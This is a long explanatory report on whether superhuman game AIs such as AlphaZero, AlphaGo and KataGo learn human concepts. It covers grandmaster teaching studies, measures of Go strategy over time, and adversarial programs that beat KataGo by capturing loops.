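The more direct test was to show the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom have held world titles and rank in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already worked on the study of how AlphaZero learned, so he knew its play well.

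The study had three phases, which lasted two hours, one hour and two hours, according to the preprint. In the first, each grandmaster chose moves in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new positions from the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report 36 to 48 puzzles per participant, which counts the repeated positions twice. Nobody told the grandmasters which positions belonged together or what the concepts were.

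| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The fourth grandmaster's score after the lesson is uncertain. The journal version gives it as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, as does the preprint's 44%. Either way, this grandmaster improved least. By the journal's counts, the four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

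### A bishop move that sets up a queen sacrifice

One concept that a grandmaster seems to have learned appears in a position just before White's ninth move. The grandmaster moved the bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5. Black can then attack the bishop by moving a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This gives White the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is now on h6.

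In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, and a few moves later White lets a bishop capture the queen. White gets that bishop and a knight in return, which is six points of material for nine. Queen sacrifices usually lead to checkmate or win material back quickly, but here White goes on developing pieces. White is better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

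Schut and colleagues give a second puzzle for the same concept. White's king is on b1, and AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2. Five moves later it advances a pawn to b4, close to its king, and lets Black's queen take the pawn. The sacrifice gives White space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called Qd2 useful but said the b4 advance "is not natural". The grandmaster missed the right move in both puzzles.

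The researchers summarise the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They also fitted a graph to link it to named concepts, and it was connected to space and to recapturing pieces. As the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't make it very clear what the two positions have in common. In the discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, one reader couldn't find a common theme, and the blogger described the concept as a mixture of easier ones.

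The grandmaster solved none of this concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. On its own, that is weak evidence of learning. A player who learned nothing and always had a one-in-four chance of solving a puzzle, the average before the lesson, would solve none of the first four puzzles 32% of the time and at least two of the next four 26% of the time. Both would happen for about 8% of concepts, so a study of 13 concepts would produce roughly one such case by luck.

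### A concept that did not get across

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also present a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The key moves in its two example puzzles are the pawn moves 33.g4 and 18.a4. The first is on the kingside and the second is on the queenside, and they come at quite different stages of their games, so the moves alone give little hint of a shared idea.

The failure could have several causes, and we can't tell them apart from the scores. Four examples may be too few for a player to learn an idea that has no name, especially when they are mixed with examples of other ideas. The puzzles in the last phase may have been harder than those in the first. Or the vector may have grouped positions that have nothing useful in common for a human player.

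Of the 13 concepts in the study, grandmasters did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. All 13 had passed the teachability filter, so an earlier copy of AlphaZero could learn them from their prototypes. That copy had the same architecture as its teacher, made many passes through the examples and could adjust every parameter directly, while the grandmasters had an hour. A person may therefore be unable to learn a concept that one checkpoint can pass to another, at least when examples are the only means of teaching it.

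### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The improvement is probably real in the limited sense that the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. All four scored higher, which would happen one time in sixteen if higher and lower scores were equally likely. Scores rose for eight of the ten concepts whose scores changed, and by the same assumption, eight or more would rise about 5% of the time.

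Schut and colleagues report stronger statistics than this, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to fit their other results. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, so eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, and this calculation treats concepts taught to the same person as independent.

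The cause of the gain is less clear. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the grandmasters would have improved after an hour with AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. After a dozen surprising solutions, a player might just learn to distrust the obvious move, which would raise the score on every concept. The researchers acknowledge the problem but argue that players at this level already look for unusual ideas routinely. That may be true, though one grandmaster's starting score of 0 out of 12 casts some doubt on it.

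The grandmaster study lacked a comparison that the team had already run on the student networks, which trained on random positions as well as on prototypes. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions, but it would have been hard to recruit because few people play this well and weaker players might not be ready for the concepts. With so few participants, the researchers gave each grandmaster a different set of concepts. This let them test more concepts, but only one person attempted each.

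Solving a puzzle also meant only agreeing with AlphaZero. The puzzles come from positions where two very strong versions of the program preferred different moves, so the weaker version would probably have failed many of them too. A grandmaster's answer that was marked wrong may still have been a good move, or even the better practical choice against a human opponent. In the position with the queen retreat, the alternatives give away White's advantage, but other puzzles may be less clear-cut.

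Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept. It supports the claim that top players can learn to choose moves more like AlphaZero's by studying its examples. Showing that they did so by acquiring these particular concepts would require a control group.

### New concepts or familiar ones in new combinations?

Chess players have names for every part of the bishop manoeuvre: provoking a weakness, giving up material for activity and attacking an exposed king. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* also gives a more ordinary reason for the bishop move. If White plays to e3 at once, Black can exchange knights, reposition the other knight and advance the f-pawn with a good game. That advance is weaker once the h-pawn has moved.

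The blogger therefore doubts that the grandmasters lacked a concept. Strong players often see an idea but reject it because they miss one critical move deep in the calculation or weigh the idea wrongly against others. A player who overlooks the queen sacrifice has little reason to care whether the pawn is on h6 or h7. On this view, AlphaZero has the advantage in such positions because it calculates better.

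The team chose positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed in their *policies*, before any search, which partly answers the blogger's objection. The versions therefore differed at least partly in what the network had learned, and not only in how far the program looked ahead during a game. But the objection is about the grandmasters, and it may still be right about them. A useful test would give them the key variations and ask them only to judge the resulting positions. If they then chose AlphaZero's move without any lesson, what they had lacked was calculation.

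Schut and colleagues find that AlphaZero's concepts often combine known ideas and apply them in ways that go against the usual human principles. They do not claim that the ideas themselves are new. Their definition of superhuman knowledge covers both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people have. They suggest that people learn which concepts matter in which kinds of position, and that these habits narrow their choices. AlphaZero formed its own associations. It puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also trains to play optimally, whereas human players may aim at an opponent's weaknesses, including limited time and energy.

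They also argue that a combination can be a new concept if it belongs to particular arrangements of pieces and changes how a player should approach them. This is reasonable, because a player who has learned to look for forks, which are attacks on two pieces at once, finds moves that a player who knows only about single attacks will miss. By this standard, a combination of familiar parts can be a new concept if it works as a unit that someone can learn from a few cases and reuse in others.

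The researchers argue that any description in words will resemble existing ideas, because words already express those ideas. If so, a familiar-sounding description can never show that a concept is old, which makes the claim of novelty hard to refute. The method itself returns weights and examples rather than descriptions, whereas Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, have language models explain engine moves in words. The claim of novelty therefore has to be supported by evidence of transfer, which is reasonable for the student networks and thin for people.

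The study offers stronger evidence that AlphaZero weighs and combines known ideas differently from grandmasters than that it has ideas with no human counterpart. The grandmasters called moves "something new" and "very complicated", but they could usually explain the point of a move after seeing the continuation. That would be surprising if the plans relied on ideas wholly foreign to them.

### Late concepts, and teachable ones

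Even a new combination of known ideas would count against the strong claim about learning order. If the best players lacked any of the 13 concepts as a reusable unit, AlphaZero is a counterexample to the extent that its learning order was human-like.

The study cannot show when AlphaZero began learning concepts unfamiliar to human players, so it does not establish that the program first learned human chess and then went beyond it. The concepts come from late in training because the researchers looked for them there. If AlphaZero had picked up a strange and useful idea after 50,000 updates and kept it, both late versions would have used it and chosen the same moves, so those positions would not have entered the sample.

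Running the same search on earlier pairs of checkpoints, such as those at 32,000 and 64,000 updates, would help show when the machine-only concepts developed. If few early vectors passed the novelty filter but many late ones did, AlphaZero's learning would have moved from familiar ideas to unfamiliar ones. A roughly constant share would suggest that machine-only concepts developed alongside the human ones from the start.

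The teachability filter introduces a different bias. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that people could learn, so they borrowed the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with guidance. Selecting for that zone makes sense for teaching, but it favors the concepts most likely to become shared, so the ones that survive are a poor sample of everything AlphaZero knows that people don't. The method can't show how many unteachable concepts exist, because it discards any it finds, and the 97.6% figure doesn't count them either.

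The search that comes before the filter excludes other kinds of concept. It looks only for sparse weighted sums in two layers, so it would miss an idea that the network encodes in a more complicated way. It also looks for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several at once.

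## Could human progress at Go have predicted how superhuman programs play?

Human progress at Go would have only partly predicted how superhuman programs play. Professionals already chose many of the moves engines now recommend, but AlphaGo won games with moves that teachers had warned against. Amateurs leave less of the board unsettled as they improve, yet strong engines leave more unsettled than professionals did before 2016.

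Schut and colleagues had to extract AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts from its network. In Go, anyone watching could see some of the programs' departures from human practice, and records of human games over a long period show where play had been heading before the programs arrived.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Go players count the lines of the 19×19 board from the nearest edge. Surrounding territory takes fewer stones close to the edge. Stones farther out have influence, meaning they help in later fights over the area around them. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* (2017) repeats a Go saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory and the second only defeat.

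A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side facing the centre. It presses the opponent toward the edge, so the player who places it gains influence and the opponent gains territory. The higher the shoulder hit, the more territory the opponent gets. Players therefore learn from a young age to use it only on the third or fourth line, as AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, recalls in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

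In the second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, AlphaGo's move 37 was an unconventional shoulder hit on the fifth line. Some players thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo five months earlier, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the program calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move. AlphaGo could estimate this because this version had first trained on expert human games, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

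Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, later ran the game through KataGo, a superhuman open-source engine, and found that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning rose most sharply at move 50. AlphaGo, playing Black, made the odd-numbered moves, so move 50 was Lee's, and it was probably a serious mistake. Move 37 therefore probably didn't win the game by itself, but that doesn't mean it was weak. An engine's estimate already assumes good play to come, so even a brilliant move may barely raise it.

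Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had estimated odds of 1 in 10,000, and it helped him win. People can find moves that are almost impossible according to a model of human play, so the odds alone don't show that AlphaGo had a concept Lee lacked.

### Taking the corner early

AlphaGo also reversed a common teaching about corners. A player can invade a corner at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges and underneath an opponent's stone, and secure a small territory while the opponent builds a wall facing the centre. This was normal later in a game, but teachers discouraged it in the opening, when the board is mostly empty and a wall can influence much of it.

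AlphaGo invaded early but left out some of the textbook moves, which would have settled the corner and given the opponent more influence. This made the invading stones slightly less secure, but they could still escape along the side, or AlphaGo could finish the sequence later. By spring 2017, DeepMind knew of at least one professional who had tried this in an official game. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) reports that the commentary room gasped that May when the Chinese champion Ke Jie played on a 3-3 point at the seventh move of his first game against AlphaGo.

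AlphaGo also went against the usual advice in other games. In one, it placed six stones along the second line to keep White's stones apart, even though they gained only four points of territory. In a corner sequence known as the Magic Sword, it often let the opponent build a strong wall and then played nearby to reduce the wall's value.

Go players can explain all these choices with words they already had, such as influence, territory and connection. AlphaGo differed from human players in how much it valued each of these in a particular position, much as AlphaZero differed from grandmasters in how much it valued material. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, says the general lesson is about timing. Players used to complete the standard corner sequences, and they learned from the engines that they can stop partway through any sequence if another part of the board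 matters more.

The famous moves are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that broke the rules people were taught. AlphaGo usually played the standard corner sequences. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, found that about 40% of professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice. With hundreds of legal moves available, random play would almost never match it. Human teaching therefore predicted much of what engines do, but it didn't predict which of its own rules would fail.

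### Sixty-six years with little improvement

Shin and colleagues used more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, and looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. The quality score is

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

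If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional scores 97. The researchers then estimated how quality changed from year to year, allowing for differences between players.

The quality of professionals' opening play was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. The researchers had expected more progress before 2016. Professionals may have improved in the middle game and endgame, which the study mostly leaves out. But by this measure, anyone who extended the trend from 2015 would have predicted almost no change in opening play, with no hint that much better moves existed.

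The researchers also measured novelty. They found the move at which each game first left every earlier sequence in the records. If two players repeat a known sequence for nine moves and then leave it, the new move is move 10. These moves had been coming later as the records grew, but after 2016 they came earlier. Their quality changed as well:

| | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
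| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| The first new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

The figures are percentage points of win rate from the study's regression, which compares moves by the same player at the same stage of the game. Before AlphaGo, playing a new move lowered a professional's win rate by about 0.6 points on average, which may help explain why opening theory was so stable. Afterwards the drop was only about 0.1 points, but new moves were still not better than other moves on average.

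Players could have achieved this by memorising engine moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among replies to opponents who had just departed from the engine's line. It rose for moves 21 to 50 too, when 99% of games had left all recorded sequences. Adding 600,000 engine moves to the records, as if they had come before AlphaGo, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

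Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the tests can't rule out a bias from KataGo itself. Professionals who study with engines could pick up KataGo's preferences, including its mistaken ones, and score higher as a result. The study also has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established that AI caused the novelty or that the novelty caused the improvement.

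Later work found a smaller disruption. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, tracked the first two moves in 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. Moves three to five showed a similar spike.

The two studies are compatible. Beheim's measure compares each year with the one before, so a return to normal means that openings stopped changing quickly, and players may well have kept the new ones. It also covers too few moves to include an invasion like Ke Jie's on move seven. Cerioli and colleagues cite other research that found players converged on fewer patterns after AI arrived. That can happen even if players depart from the old game records earlier, because many of them may be choosing the same new moves.

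Beheim's longer record gives another reason not to extend historical trends. Human opening theory changed direction several times before any engine was strong enough to influence it. One opening vanished during Japan's Edo period, which ended in 1868, and came back in the late twentieth century. In the 1930s professionals tried many radical openings, and their successors abandoned nearly all of them.

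### Measuring an unsettled board

An early 3-3 invasion leaves a corner unfinished while play moves elsewhere. Cerioli and colleagues measured what they call strategic tension, which is how much is left unfinished across the whole board and how much one part of the board depends on another.

KataGo first estimates who will end up owning each intersection, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The board is then divided into groups, which are connected stones of one colour, and contested zones, which are areas of empty intersections that neither player clearly owns.

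Next, they add a stone at random for the player whose turn it is and see how the ownership estimates change. If the same stone changes the outlook for two units, those units probably depend on each other. After repeating this with several random stones, they give each pair of units a weight:

*w*(*i*, *j*) = *F*(*dᵢⱼ*) × |mean of Δ*ᵢ*Δ*ⱼ*| × √(*EᵢEⱼ*) / *N*

Δ*ᵢ* is the change in ownership around unit *i*, so the middle term is large when two units regularly change together. *F* makes the weight smaller as the distance *dᵢⱼ* between the units grows, according to

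*F*(*d*) = *e*^(−*d*/*L*₀), with *L*₀ = √(*m*/π)

Here *m* is the number of legal moves, so links reach less far as the board fills up. *N* is 19, the width of the board. When both units are groups, *E* is 1 divided by the group's number of liberties (the empty points next to it), which gives more weight to groups close to capture. When a group borders a contested zone, *E* is the number of liberties for the group and *n*²/19 for a zone of *n* points, so larger zones count for more.

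The tension of the position, λ₁, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these weights. It measures how much a disturbance grows as it passes repeatedly from unit to unit. In a made-up example, a board has six groups in three separate pairs, and each link has a weight of 1. Each group passes the disturbance only to its partner, so the total stays the same and λ₁ is 1. If all six groups were linked to one another with the same weights, each would receive the disturbance from five others, and λ₁ would be 5. The player could then no longer deal with one fight at a time.

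To compare sets of games, Cerioli and colleagues average the tension at each move and add up the averages over the first 200 moves. Tension usually builds in the opening, peaks in the middle game and falls as groups become settled. It is largely separate from who is winning. In 70 games between AlphaGo and professionals, changes in win rate explained only about 2% of the variation in changes in tension.

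### Amateurs lower the tension and professionals raised it

Amateur Go ranks count down from high kyu numbers to 1 kyu and then up through the dan ranks. Cerioli and colleagues found that tension fell steadily from 18-kyu beginners to 9-dan players. Beginners' games had far more tension than games of random moves. It fell below the random level at around 10 kyu, and in the top dan ranks it approached that of modern professionals.

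Beginners create tension by fighting at close quarters. They often put stones next to the opponent's and next to their own, reply close to the previous move, and capture a lot. As players improve, they make their groups safe and leave local fights sooner to play elsewhere.

Professional games show the opposite trend. Professionals from 2016 to 2026 sustained more tension than those from 2000 to 2015, and Leela Zero, another open-source engine, sustained slightly more still around the middle-game peak. Tension in professional games rose overall from 1980 to 2026 (*R*² = 0.643, *p* = 0.002). A straight line accounts for about 64% of the variation between four-year periods, each with about 150 games.

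A straight line doesn't show when the rise happened, however. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. AlphaGo can't have started a rise that began eight years before its match with Lee. Cerioli and colleagues point to early programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. This explanation seems weak for the early years. Go programs remained at about strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*), so professionals had little reason to copy them. Online play or a different mix of tournaments in the sample could also have contributed.

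Opening quality, as scored by Shin and colleagues, stayed nearly flat until 2016, so the first eight years of rising tension did not bring noticeably better openings. After 2016, tension and quality rose together, which fits the idea that professionals were learning from engines but doesn't show that higher tension made their play better.

### Three sources of high tension

Beginners, random players and engines can all produce high tension, so Cerioli and colleagues also compared the average distance between consecutive moves and the number of captured stones. Beginners' games combine short distances with many captures, and their tension comes from crowded local fights. Random players place stones all over the board, leaving scattered, weak groups that any new stone can affect. Modern professionals and evenly matched engines differ from both groups on these measures, and the researchers attribute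 their tension to coordination across the whole board.

Neither distance nor captures measures coordination directly, so the researchers tested the idea with artificial games. These games involved no planning but copied where different players tend to put their stones, such as how far from the edge and how close to the last move. The games that copied a mixed group of tournament programs had the lowest tension of all the artificial games, whereas those programs' real games had very high tension. Where the programs tend to play therefore doesn't explain the tension, which probably comes from planning.

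That mixed group is a poor model of superhuman play, though. Its members ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, and its median game ended with a lead of 70.5 points, compared with 12.4 for modern professionals. Mismatches alone raise tension, as the researchers found by having KataGo play with 1,000 search simulations per move against a copy that used two. The mixed group still had more tension than professionals in games with similar final margins, but Leela Zero games and evenly matched KataGo games are better guides to superhuman play.

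On simple measures, professionals' play has moved closer to the engines' over the decades, mainly because professionals capture more stones. They also play slightly closer to the previous move than before 2016, and more often in contact with enemy stones. Amateurs change in the opposite direction on all three measures as they improve, so top professionals became slightly more like beginners in these respects while their opening moves were getting better.

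### Would the human learning curve have pointed the wrong way?

Leela Zero plays with slightly more tension than professionals do, meaning that it leaves more unsettled. A straight line through the amateur ranks would have predicted the opposite, because amateurs leave less unsettled as they improve. But the curve flattens in the top ranks, and extending the flat part would have predicted that engines leave about as much unsettled as modern professionals, which is nearly right.

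The ranked games also date from 2018 and 2019, when amateurs could already study with superhuman engines, so they don't show what the learning curve looked like before AlphaGo. If that curve fell to the lower tension of professionals at that time, the prediction would have been even further off. Testing this would require ranked amateur games from before 2016.

Cerioli and colleagues argue that professionals' rising tension can't be due to general improvement, because better amateurs have less tension. They assume that the amateur trend continues among professionals, which is the point in doubt. More skill could reduce tension while players are learning to keep their groups safe, but raise it once they can manage several unsettled areas at once.

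The researchers report that KataGo's tension falls as it searches more and as they replace fewer of its moves with random ones. So within a single engine, stronger play goes with less tension, as it does among amateurs. The human trend seems to hold within each type of player, but it doesn't predict the difference between humans and engines. In chess, however, Cerioli and colleagues report that tension rises with human skill, and their earlier work found that AI sustains more tension than people do. Extrapolating from human progress would therefore have correctly predicted whether AI sustains more or less tension than people in chess, but not in Go.

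All these results depend on KataGo's ownership estimates. The researchers compared them with Leela Zero's in 50 positions and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, so the estimates are not peculiar to one engine. However, both engines learned in a similar way and could make the same errors. KataGo also evaluates a beginner's position by how strong players would continue it, so it may treat a group as safe when neither beginner knows how to save or kill it.

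Engines and modern professionals differ little in tension but greatly in strength. Beheim puts the highest human Elo rating below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185, which would give the human an expected score of less than 0.1%. In 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo by two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones. Morse told Lantz that Shin calculated better than KataGo in that match, and that the engine's real advantage was in judging which of several good outcomes was best. If he is right, tension doesn't capture most of the difference between engines and professionals, because a professional can leave as much unsettled as an engine does and still misjudge its value.

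### Habits that experts unlearn

Poker offers a clearer case of a superhuman program succeeding with a habit that players drop as they improve. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, partly with overbets, bets much larger than the money already in the pot. In an account included by Dharna and colleagues, its co-creator Noam Brown says top players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players, who often bet everything for no reason. Libratus made these bets with the right balance of strong and weak hands, and overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

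Something similar happened in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Meta's program Diplodocus often committed to one ally from the start, even when this left it open to attack. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, says that as people gain experience they learn to abandon this approach and wait to see who is friendly, which gives more consistent results. He suspects that experts could improve their average result by copying the program, but he dislikes the risk of ruining a game he would otherwise do well in.

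These recollections come from people close to the programs and appear in a collection devoted to surprising behaviour, so they don't show how common such reversals are. But they suggest two reasons why a human learning curve can mislead. Learners may give up a risky habit because they can't yet do it well, or because they value steady results more than a higher average. A self-taught agent whose only goal is to win may return to the habit once it is strong enough to make it work.

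## Which human concepts weaken or go missing in superhuman agents?

The clearest case is Go, where superhuman programs misjudge groups of stones that form a closed loop, although ordinary players judge them easily. In chess, several human concepts become harder to detect in the later layers of strong networks, but nobody has shown that the networks stop using them.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

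Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program to beat it. The adversary started with random parameters and learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the team had to run that network but did not need to inspect its parameters.

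A random player would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little. The adversary therefore trained first against an early checkpoint without search, then faced later checkpoints and more search as it improved.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. The team then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This one discovered the loops, and it beat KataGo with or without the patch. Its results without the patch were:

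| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4,096 simulations make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More simulations help, but in five positions from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

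The adversary plays at a beginner's level. It ranked at about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games on a public server, and a novice on the team beat it. But its method is simple enough for people to copy. The team's Go expert studied its games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the server, which ran a version of KataGo. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

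### What KataGo gets wrong about loops

In a typical game, the adversary soon falls far behind. It leaves a small group that looks dead, and KataGo's stones around that group gradually join up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture.

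People judge a group that forms a loop by the same rules as any other group. It dies if the opponent can fill all its liberties, the empty points next to it. To check that the loop itself causes KataGo's error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the loop without changing the best moves or which groups were alive. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two positions very differently.

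The team also compared the network's activations within each pair. A few sets of activations in layer 26 differed strongly when one position had a loop and the other didn't, but not when the loop was already broken in both. So the network responds to loops, and a probe could probably detect them in that layer. But KataGo evaluates the position wrongly when it responds this way, so a successful probe would not show that it can evaluate loops correctly.

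KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Information about liberties spreads from stone to stone, and in a ring it may return to where it started and be counted again. In a made-up example, if a ring had five liberties and the count went round three times, the network would count 15. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and it would have to explain why the network miscounts when its input already includes liberty counts from hand-written code.

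KataGo's concept of a living group matches the human one in almost every position in normal play. The two differ on loops, which are rare in ordinary games, so a researcher who fitted and tested a probe on those games could conclude that KataGo understands life and death and miss the difference. Learning times, such as the 19 hours AlphaGo Zero took to learn life and death, could hide a similar difference.

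KataGo can also fail to apply a simple idea consistently. The team built a position in which Black wins by joining two of its groups whenever White plays between them, and by joining any other two when White plays elsewhere. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games, perhaps because a single mistake loses the game. Such a position would almost never occur in a real game, but a person who noticed the rule could easily follow it.

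None of this refutes the strong claim that a human-like learning order guarantees human-like concepts, because similar Go programs, which learned ladders late, did not clearly learn in a human-like order. Under the weak claim, we would expect more gaps in such agents. The gap involving loops is consistent with that, but many things besides learning order could have caused it.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

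In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-picked positions with loops, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary hardly ever won. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing loops.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in which every point on the board can use information directly from every other point. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information mainly from neighbouring points, so distant stones affect each other only after many layers.

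All the defended programs lost games to newly trained adversaries that used loops. The 27% in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work.

| Defended program | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
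| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows do not show whether KataGo was getting better or worse, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. For example, after the nine rounds, an adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

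The new loops differed from the old ones in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variations subtle and about equally easy to handle, but the networks often had to learn each one separately. The defended programs had learned a collection of loops but not yet the general concept, judged by Schut and colleagues' test of whether a learner can handle new cases. More examples might eventually be enough to teach the concept, since the networks learned to resist any fixed attack with fairly little training.

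### Is self-play responsible?

Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that sets up loops, so it may never have to learn to judge them. Their experiment does not isolate self-play, and they allow that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

Later evidence suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. The network played the original adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained loops, and lost 70% of the games. Loops are rare in human games as well, so a shortage of examples could explain the failure under either kind of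 training.

The mixed network lost only 24%. It also predicted more accurately who would end up owning the points in question. On the same scale from −1 to +1 as KataGo's estimates, its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. But always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so even the mixed network must have been badly wrong about some loops.

The design of the network therefore seems to matter, but Ju and colleagues tested their mixed network only against the old adversary. KataGo and the nine-round program had also learned to beat that adversary before new adversaries found variations that worked. The mixed network would need to be tested against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

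The newest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. The project has since released more networks, including a strong one in March 2026, and these experiments don't show whether the newer networks still misjudge loops.

### Concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later layers

The chess evidence is about what researchers can read from a network, not mistakes in its play. McGrath and colleagues used probes to predict Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces) from AlphaZero's layers. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, the probes' accuracy for these scores peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply.

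McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may use the information in a further calculation and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. In either case, they think these concepts are probably intermediate steps that later layers build on.

Other results from the same study support this reading. A probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move became more accurate all the way through the network, even as the general threat score became harder to read. A simple count of pieces also remained easy to read at every layer, unlike Stockfish's material score, which depends partly on the position. The network therefore still encoded who had more pieces, while Stockfish's particular way of valuing them, which AlphaZero may never have shared, became harder to read.

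The drop for material appeared only after about 100,000 training updates. Around the same time, the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's evaluation were settling close to the textbook ones. So material was becoming harder to read from the later layers while the network's evaluations still reflected it in a human-like way.

### A chess network tested with shuffled pieces

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* interprets a similar decline more pessimistically. The researchers studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level, about 2750 Elo, without search. They fitted probes at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18, using positions that experts had labelled with six strategic concepts.

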